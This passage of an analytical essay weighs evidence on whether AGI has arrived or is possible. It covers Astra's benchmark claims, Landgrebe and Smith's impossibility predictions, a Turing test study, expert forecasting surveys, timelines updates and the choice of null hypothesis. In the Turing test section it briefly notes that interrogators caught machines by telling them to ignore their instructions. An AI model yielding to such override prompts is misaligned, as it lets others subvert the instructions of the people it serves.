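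Several philosophers commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found these replies too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but treats requiring human physical abilities as human-centred bias. Will Conner added that Hawking was an embodied human with his own goals. The example shows that someone can stay intelligent after losing the ability to move, but not that a system could acquire the same intelligence without ever having moved. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the essay for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters if general intelligence comes in degrees, as it does on Legg and Hutter's measure, because a system could then have general intelligence below the human level.

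Tim Maudlin's objection is more basic. In his view, output alone doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent, because a gigantic look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He accepts that such a table would be too big to fit in the universe. An inference to the best explanation has to use everything one knows, including where the output came from. Someone in a grocery can recognise fruit at a glance, for example, but would have to look harder after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing wax pears.

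This is a good reason not to interpret a machine's exam results as we would a person's. But behaviour may still be enough when the question is about performance. Just as the shopper can bite the pear, people who worry that a machine has memorised its answers can give it problems nobody has solved. The machine couldn't have memorised a solution that nobody had found.

### The reply, and what happened next

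Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the related point that a system can match human answers without using the same process. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds could do it with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly about people. In one experiment the paper describes, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. The paper also cites medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers after researchers removed key information, then became unstable when the questions changed slightly. The models had probably learned patterns in the exam questions that let them answer without the patient's details.

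In their view, general intelligence requires flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and scores on fixed tests don't establish it. They also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years.

Later results have weakened part of each case. The pigeon comparison now looks weak. The pigeons could not go beyond the kind of task they had practised, whereas Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, and OpenAI's unreleased model found new constructions in fields where specialists had been stuck for years. The economic argument was never very strong evidence about ability, because firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology and Acemoglu's figure is a forecast. An intellectual achievement can also have little economic value. Aaronson, for example, says he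 knows of no direct practical use for any of the October theorems.

The demand for reliability has held up much better. Nine months after the exchange in *Nature*, *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models still make mistakes on questions most people find trivial.

Machines have reached the third tier of evidence proposed by Chen and colleagues, at least in mathematics. This helps their case and goes beyond what they had claimed, but the way it happened undermines the tiers. Ranking evidence in tiers makes sense for people because human abilities tend to occur together, and a person who can prove a famous conjecture can certainly count coffee mugs. A machine's success at the top tier doesn't guarantee the abilities below it, so we can't infer general competence from expert performance as we do with people.

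The charge of retreating fits some sceptics, but not Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They had already said in their reply that correct solutions to open mathematical problems were not enough, so they can't be accused of adding reliability to their requirements after the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. The charge would better fit someone who said in 2025 that no language model would ever produce an original idea and who now has a new objection.

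Standards also fall when companies redefine AGI as something they are about to sell. Changing a standard is sometimes right. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and when narrow programs became champions, the sensible conclusion was that chess had been a bad test. The main difference between learning from a result and evading it is whether people said in advance what they would accept as evidence. Gary Marcus did this with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, listing ten very different tasks and saying that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

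### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later decide that AGI had been created around this time, perhaps with this model. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

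In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, checked the claims against tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It noted that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Several of the proposed tests had never been run on Astra.

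The society also points out that abilities spread over several systems do not belong to any one of them, which is easy to miss in a list of AI's achievements. "AGI is already here" is a claim that at least one existing machine has the whole range of abilities. In the same month, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra only helped to check it. The Riemann proof came from an internal version of Claude, the ARC-AGI-3 record from Astra, and whatever robots can do from still other systems.

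By Chen and colleagues' definition, the case for general intelligence is now strong on tasks that a person could do in writing within a few hours. It is weaker on vision, reliability over many steps and lasting learning, which are a large part of what people do with their minds, so "almost all cognitive tasks" still seems to be an overstatement. Someone who thinks a scholar with poor eyesight and a bad memory has general intelligence could reasonably disagree, although that scholar, unlike these systems, would know which pictures they needed help with.

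### Which predictions of the impossibility arguments have failed?

Landgrebe and Smith said what machines would never do, and some of the results bear directly on their list.

| Machines will not be able to | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | How the prediction stands |
|---|---|---|
| Reply appropriately throughout any conversation | In one experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they took actual humans for one | Failing for short typed conversations, open for long ones |
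| Respond reliably to urgent cries for help, or understand puns | None of the results above tests this | Open |
| Match people's social and ethical abilities | Models rated news sources too confidently when evidence was thin | Standing, on little evidence |
| Cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data | Proofs of open conjectures; unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 | Failed |
| Stay reliable as conditions keep changing | The best models averaged 86 per cent for consistency on easy questions, even without changing conditions | Standing |
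| Acquire practical intelligence | Astra's results come from work on a computer | Open |

The failed prediction matters because it follows from their central claim that a learning system is tied to the distribution of its training data. They could reply that developers tuned their models for ARC-AGI-3, but that wouldn't explain the conjecture, since nobody can tune a model towards a proof that doesn't exist yet. A better reply would be that mathematics and games have fixed rules, while human affairs do not. That may be true, but it is a much narrower claim than the original, and anyone who makes it should say which unfamiliar problems without fixed rules would count against it if an AI solved them.

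Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that the AI systems of the near future would be decoys that fail under rigorous testing. *Humanity's First Exam* gives this prediction some support, because the failures it reports appear only under careful testing. But AI systems have also produced proofs that passed a proof checker, which is about as rigorous as testing gets.

The argument from Gödel's theorem is harder to test. Every proof that Lean accepts is a theorem of a formal system, and Lucas never denied that machines could produce those. Such proofs therefore don't refute his strict claim that each machine must miss some truth a person can see. Penrose went further and argued that mathematicians have an understanding that helps them do mathematics and that no computer can imitate. In October a model working mostly from single prompts settled questions that mathematicians had spent decades on.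 Penrose could still say that the model understood none of it, but he would then have to accept that finding the proofs did not require understanding in his sense.

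## How have confident predictions turned out, and what do experts now expect?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 they were still far from that. The most successful AI programs of the time were expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists to narrow jobs such as diagnosing infections or checking computer orders. They couldn't learn a new job, and the market for them collapsed a few years later.

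Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had already predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They were right that machines could do both, but badly wrong about the dates. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nearly thirty years late, and the theorem arguably took longer still.

Hubert Dreyfus is often cited as a sceptic who was wrong. In a 1965 paper he mocked the chess forecast, pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. But Dreyfus had been describing the programs of his day, which were bad, and hadn't said that computers would never beat an amateur. He argued that strong players notice promising moves without working through the alternatives, and that a program that had to work through them would be overwhelmed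 as they multiplied. Deep Blue coped by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that it didn't play as people do, but he underestimated how well a program could play by searching.

Turing's 1950 paper contains a forecast that is easier to check. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* quotes his belief that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

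### The Turing test of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game in roughly this form for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both tried to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator chose which one was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

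In some games the model had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background facts such as recent news. In others it also had a persona to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. The software delayed each message to imitate reading and typing.

The table shows how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

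| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people it was competing against. Turing's forecast required a machine to win only 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 did that even without the persona, so the forecast came true about 25 years late.

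Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing expected. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its games, partly because some interrogators didn't expect an AI to be rude. Jones told Popular Science that passing is neither sufficient for intelligence nor necessary, since an intelligent machine could fail by using the wrong slang.

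### Does it refute Landgrebe and Smith?

The result does not refute Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 claim as they worded it. They argued that a machine could never master human dialogue in its full generality, because no mathematical model could capture conversation. Mastery, as they described it, requires the machine to hold a spoken conversation of any length, see the other person and respond to gestures and expressions, and do more than react to questions. They had already said that Turing's version of the test was not a useful criterion for AGI. A typed chat with a median length of eight messages is much easier than the conversation they described.

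But the same paper makes a bolder prediction, that most people will "rapidly sense" that a machine is not normal, because it has no intentions of its own. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person in 185 of 254 games, so the prediction failed, at least for short typed conversations. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably object that a persona with such brief replies reveals little. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but most didn't think to do either.

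The original claim would be hard to test decisively, because no finite number of successful conversations can cover every possible length. Both sides would have to agree on a sufficient length, such as a week of video calls with a colleague.

Landgrebe and Smith also judged a method by an early example of it. They noted that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in one test, and argued that such systems would not learn to speak as people do, even with vastly more data. GPT-4.5, a much larger model of the same general kind, appeared just over five years later. Simon had made the opposite mistake when he used AI's early successes to predict how fast the rest would come.

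### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Sceptics list the predicted dates that passed without AGI, and believers list the things that people said machines would never do but that machines now do. Such lists are weak evidence, because whoever compiles one already knows how each prediction turned out and can pick out the failures. Suppose optimists made 1,000 forecasts. A critic could fill a page with twenty failed ones whether 900 had come true or only 100, so the page should not change anyone's opinion of optimists.

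People also remember extreme predictions better than sensible ones. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. That was a good forecast, since no such machine existed 50 years later, but it is much less famous than Simon's.

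Predictions with a date and predictions of "never" also fail in different ways. A prediction that a human-level machine would arrive by 1985 was wrong once that year ended, even if the machine arrives in 2030. A prediction that it will never arrive can be refuted at any time but cannot be confirmed. Sceptics' predictions of this kind are therefore all either refuted or still open, so a list of the refuted ones is bound to make sceptics look bad.

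A fairer test is to record predictions in advance and then score all of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this with a survey of predictions about 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The group had also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Although they graded their own predictions, they had made it possible for others to do so too.

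Someone who correctly predicts next year's benchmarks can still be wrong about AGI. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that the field doesn't have enough resolved forecasts to judge how reliable its methods are. Language models drafted the review, and people checked it.

### Doubts about a method

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. In it, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

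Someone can have this doubt about one method and still expect another to work, and many respondents seem to have had another in mind. AAAI (2025) reports that 62 per cent of those who answered its questions on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. In the report's chapter on robots, an expert panel, rather than the survey respondents, says that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that perform at the human level or beyond.

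Journalists gave very different impressions of the survey. The Decoder's headline is about language models, although the question covered all current approaches. RTInsights (2025) titled its article *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, though it acknowledged that the survey leaves open whether AGI is feasible.

Answers to the question are also hard to score. The leading systems of 2026 combine larger models with more reinforcement learning and elaborate harnesses, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025. If such a system became AGI, some of the 76 per cent could still say they had been right.

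The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds from universities and a fifth students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose robots, so the 76 per cent figure probably describes only those who chose AGI.

### How many experts say "never"?

Surveys seldom offer "never" as an answer, but the computer scientist Oren Etzioni included it in 2016 when he asked 193 Fellows of the AAAI, a group of distinguished researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), none of those who replied expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never".

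The question was about machines far above the human level, so a Fellow could answer "never" and still expect AGI. But anyone who thought AGI would never arrive should also have answered "never", so if the answers were consistent, at most a quarter of those who replied held that view. Some of that quarter may have thought AGI possible but expected people to fail or to decide against building it. The poll is also ten years old and did not distinguish between expecting superintelligence in 30 years and expecting it in 1,000.

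### Asking for a date

Most surveys ask when AGI will arrive, and small changes in wording can move the answer by decades. Katja Grace and her colleagues have run several large surveys of AI researchers, and their 2023 survey produced dates of 2047 for machines that do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that people answering the question about labour first had to consider four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher. Perhaps thinking about real jobs reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar gap in an earlier survey.

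80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports an even odder pair of answers from 2023. The median respondent gave AI a 25 per cent chance of being able to do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5 per cent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. An AI researcher's job consists of tasks, so the second figure should not be lower than the first. Experts who answer this inconsistently probably don't have a precise date in mind.

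Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts, the research group behind these surveys, asks some people when the chance will reach a given level and others what the chance will be by a given year. Sarma and colleagues note that a question's framing can shift the estimated date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Researchers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI, and the experts' average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

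Despite these problems, forecasts have clearly moved earlier. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from the survey a year before. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact. Forecasters follow the same news and read each other's work, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent.

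### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its AI. METR estimated that progress was about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Five days later the AI Futures Project drastically shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a system would count as AGI by most standards that don't require physical skills.

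Lifland and colleagues admit that the report surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4 per cent. When something that improbable seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement was wrong. They mostly look for faults in the model, but there are reasons to question the measurement too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

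Their other evidence is mostly extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations depend on recent trends continuing, and some use employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the same evidence seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

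The forecasts have also been unstable. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but changes this large suggest the earlier dates were much less certain than they looked, and the new ones may be too.

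These disputes are about when AGI will arrive, not whether it is possible. Someone who thinks 2027 is absurdly early may still expect AGI in 2040, and even if the AI Futures Project's forecast is wrong by twenty years, that would not be evidence that AGI will never arrive.

### Who answers, and what do they have to gain?

People who choose to work on AGI are more likely than others to think that it is coming. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, the largest group of respondents, 72 out of 170, came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) similarly argued that people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to become leaders in AI safety. Surveying a wider range of researchers reduces this problem, but many don't reply; only 21 per cent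 did in the earlier survey by Grace's team.

Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Company leaders have the most obvious commercial interest, because investors pay for the prospect of AGI, but they also know about systems that nobody else has seen, so their forecasts deserve some weight. 80,000 Hours thinks progress will probably be slower than they expect, though perhaps only by a few years.

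Independent evaluators can have less obvious conflicts of interest. METR takes no money from the AI companies, but it could write its November report only because Anthropic let its staff in. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR now requires anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw.

Sceptics can have interests as well. Researchers who have spent their careers on symbolic methods may hope that scaling neural networks won't be enough. Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper, which lists the address of Landgrebe's AI company, recommends narrow systems for tasks such as checking repair bills, including one the two had described earlier. Such interests are a reason to examine someone's evidence more closely. They matter most for forecasts that depend on data only the companies can see, and least for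 arguments like Landgrebe and Smith's, which anyone can check.

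## What should the null hypothesis be?

People who can't settle whether AGI is possible often argue about which side wins by default. A sceptic may call "machines cannot match people" the null hypothesis and keep it until someone builds AGI. A believer may instead choose "there is nothing special about neurons" and keep that until someone finds an obstacle. Both borrow the idea from statistics, where the null hypothesis is favoured by default for reasons that mostly don't apply here.

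### What a null does in a statistical test

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads. Their null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. They toss it 20 times and get 15 heads. If the null hypothesis were true, 15 or more heads would come up in only about 2 per cent of such experiments.

To calculate that 2 per cent, known as a P value, they have to assume not only the null but also that the tosses don't affect each other, that they planned 20 tosses instead of stopping when the count looked good, and that they would have reported any result. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call the full set of assumptions the statistical model. A low P value is evidence against the set as a whole, so it isn't enough to identify which assumption is wrong.

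If the coin had landed heads 12 times, there would be little reason to reject the null, because a fair coin gives 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. But that wouldn't show the coin is fair, since a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time would fit the result even better. To conclude that a null is true, or near enough, researchers need another method. The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* recommends Bayesian methods or equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is too small to matter.

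"AGI is impossible" can't serve as a statistical null hypothesis. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives a probability for every possible number of heads in a series of flips. "AGI is impossible" implies only that nobody will ever build AGI, and gives no probability that a model will prove a famous conjecture or miscount coffee mugs. "AGI is possible" has the same problem, since it is compatible with success next year or in a thousand years. There has also been only one history of AI research, and nobody has a model of how it might have gone differently.

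A test's power is its chance of rejecting the null when the null is false. Suppose the null is "AGI is impossible", only a finished AGI could overturn it, and engineers will build the first one in 2060. The test has no power before then because it would give the same result whether the null was true or false, so nobody could learn anything from it.

Narrower hypotheses can work as nulls, such as the hypothesis that a model is only guessing. On 200 new four-option questions, a guessing model should get about 50 right, and a score of 90 would be very hard to explain by luck. But rejecting that null shows only that the model can answer questions of that kind.

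### Häggström's "vulgopopperians"

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. The usual example is "all swans are white". One black swan refutes it, while no number of white swans can prove it. The same black swan would prove that "at least one swan is not white", a claim that no number of white swans can refute.

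In 2017 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström described a habit he called vulgopopperianism. A vulgopopperian knows a little Popper, likes the swan example and finds a similar asymmetry in every dispute, always one that puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike.

One of Häggström's examples was a seminar in Gothenburg by two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. All three seemed to agree that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether human technology could achieve it by 2100. By Häggström's account, his colleagues thought everyone could take the claim that it is out of reach as correct until someone built a superintelligence, just as one might accept that all swans are white until someone finds a black one. They dismissed the opposing evidence as showing a "mere logical possibility".

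Häggström imagined a vulgopopperian with the opposite preference, who argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a reason, such as a theorem that only blind search through an astronomical number of designs could find it. In this person's view, everyone should assume that superintelligence is within reach until somebody produces such a theorem. Häggström thinks this is just as arbitrary, and that the two hypotheses should carry the same burden of proof.

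He seems to be right about the burden. Being easy to refute doesn't make a claim likely. "All swans are white" is easy to refute, and it turned out to be false.

But Dubhashi also had a point. He had compared the fear of superintelligence to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that a disaster at CERN was improbable, while nobody had done the same for superintelligence. Dubhashi then asked whether people must work out the probability of every crazy scenario before calling something else more pressing. Nobody has time to write a safety paper about every scenario, so we need some positive reason to take one seriously. For human-level AI, the argument from the physical brain is one such reason.

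Two hypotheses can carry the same burden of proof without each having a 50 per cent chance of being true. If equal burdens meant equal chances, superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and also a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, which would leave no chance of it arriving in between. Häggström claims only that neither hypothesis is obviously more plausible before anyone looks at the evidence.

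### Can anyone falsify "true AI is possible"?

In Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, Eric Holloway argues that the claim "true AI is possible" is falsifiable. He is answering the complaint that believers can always hope for a better algorithm tomorrow. Holloway points out that scientists can sometimes show that something is impossible, as physicists did for perpetual motion machines once they knew that energy is conserved. Mathematicians have also proved limits on what algorithms can do. If the human mind exceeded just one of them, no algorithm could fully match it, and the claim would be false.

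This is a good reply, and Lucas and Penrose attempted that kind of refutation. Holloway's evidence is much weaker. In 2024 people could solve about 85 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while the best program solved 30 per cent. Holloway argued that solving the puzzles requires deriving new principles, and that people's success therefore suggests the mind is a "halting oracle", something non-mechanical that can tell whether any program will ever stop.

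But the halting problem rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program. It doesn't prevent an algorithm from solving a finite set of puzzles, or from being right 85 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, when allowed to keep its earlier reasoning, has since come close to a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Holloway's logic would imply that this computer program is also a halting oracle, which no program can be.

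Some claims in this debate are hard to falsify, such as "someone will build AGI sooner or later". Adding a date would make this claim falsifiable, but it could be true even without one. Similarly, no feasible search could refute "there is life somewhere beyond Earth", but that is no reason to assume that Earth is the only planet with life.

### Lower and higher explanations

Psychologists who study animals have argued for more than a century about what to assume about minds unlike their own. Many follow Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes it as a rule to prefer an explanation that appeals to "lower" mental abilities over one that appeals to "higher" ones, if both are plausible.

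The best-known cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave without realising it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, compare this with image-recognition networks that performed as well as people on ordinary photographs but failed when the photographs were changed in ways too small for a person to see.

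They also describe the opposite error. In early experiments, dogs lost track of a reward when a researcher put it in a container and moved the container behind a screen. The researchers concluded that dogs don't understand that hidden objects still exist. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest they do understand this. Similarly, language models have done badly at sums with large numbers partly because their software groups digits into chunks before the model receives them. When researchers reduced that problem, the models did much better.

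In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014), Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call the mistake of denying animals abilities that they share with people "anthropectomy", from the Greek for cutting out the human. Animal researchers often make "the animal lacks this ability" the null hypothesis and defend this as scientific caution. Andrews and Huss reply that proper statistical testing doesn't require this null, and that a preference for false negatives over false positives can't justify it. A false positive means rejecting a true null, so if the null were "chimpanzees can do this", wrongly denying the ability would be the false positive. Researchers therefore have to choose the null before they can know which mistake counts as a false positive.

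The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich proposes in *Experiment and Animal Minds* (2015) that the null hypothesis should be the one with the best evidence, instead of the simplest one. This would keep the statistical method but make researchers defend their choice of null.

Morgan based his canon on evolution rather than simplicity, according to one reading reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought higher abilities evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer in nature. That is a sensible reason for caution about animals, but it doesn't apply well to machines, which have no such ancestry. AI systems proved famous conjectures before they could reliably count the mugs in a picture. A better reason for caution about language models is that they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may produce the signs of an ability without having it.

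### Are people judging machines fairly?

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of AI often compare machines with an idealised picture of people. He calls this anthropofabulation. One case is the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. Human vision takes in at least ten images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 views of it from different angles, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner thinks it would be fair to count tens of thousands of examples, even though the infant seems to have seen only one.

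This narrows the gap for vision, but it doesn't work as well for games. Buckner reports that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games of Go against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Counting every position as an example wouldn't close this gap, because it would increase AlphaGo's count too. Sedol may have replayed games in his head, but he would have had to replay each one about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

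*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) separates performance on a test from the competence behind it, as Burden does. A student may know the material but fail because of nerves, or not know it but pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily accept that a language model may pass without competence but forget that it may also fail despite being competent.

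In one experiment, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra, with and without its earlier reasoning, are a more recent case of the same problem.

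Blaming the test can also become an excuse for every failure. To guard against this, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the score rises, as Lampinen did. Hidden competence also isn't enough for AGI. An assistant can't do a job if it forgets last week's instructions, even if it would do the job well with a better memory.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it works differently from a person. A network that adds numbers by an unusual method can still add, provided the method works on new numbers. One could reply that human minds have to be the yardstick because they are the only clear examples available. In an earlier draft of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf accept people as a place to start but warn against including the brain's physical make-up in the definition of an ability.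 If "reasoning" means something that neurons do, a silicon computer can't reason by definition, and no experiment could change that.

### Impossible until built, or possible because brains exist?

The rule "impossible until built" protects people from hype, and it has a good record against predictions like Herbert Simon's. But it would have been wrong about every machine that now exists until somebody built it, because it confuses "nobody has done this yet" with "nobody can". It makes more sense to start by assuming that a particular machine lacks general intelligence. Nearly all computers do, so a new one probably does too unless something about it is unusual. The leading models of 2026 are unusual enough that other computers' lack of general intelligence is only weak evidence about them.

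"Possible because brains exist" does better by Mikhalevich's standard if it means only that AGI is possible in principle. Brains are physical systems with general intelligence, and nobody has identified anything they do that a program could not reproduce. This is a conclusion from evidence, and calling it the default adds no support. It also doesn't show that people can build AGI. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but engineers couldn't learn from it how long a fusion power station would take to build.

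### Unlikely in any given decade

Most ambitious projects don't succeed in any particular year, which suggests starting with a low probability for AGI in the near future. Davidson (2021) calculates such a probability in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and has learned only how much effort went into it and that nobody has built AGI, then asks what that person should believe. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

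In the simplest version, every year has the same unknown chance of success. Let p be the probability that the person gave to success in the first year. After n years without success, the probability for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/300 and n = 70, that is 1/370. The year after that has a probability of 1/371 if the next one fails too, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

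369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent. For any m further years, it is

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The result depends heavily on p:

| Probability given to the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 without success |
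|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The top row comes from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. This seemingly neutral rule would have made AGI 91 per cent likely within ten years of 1956, or 99 per cent if each trial were a month instead of a year. So there is no neutral value of p, and people have to choose one by comparing AGI with other projects.

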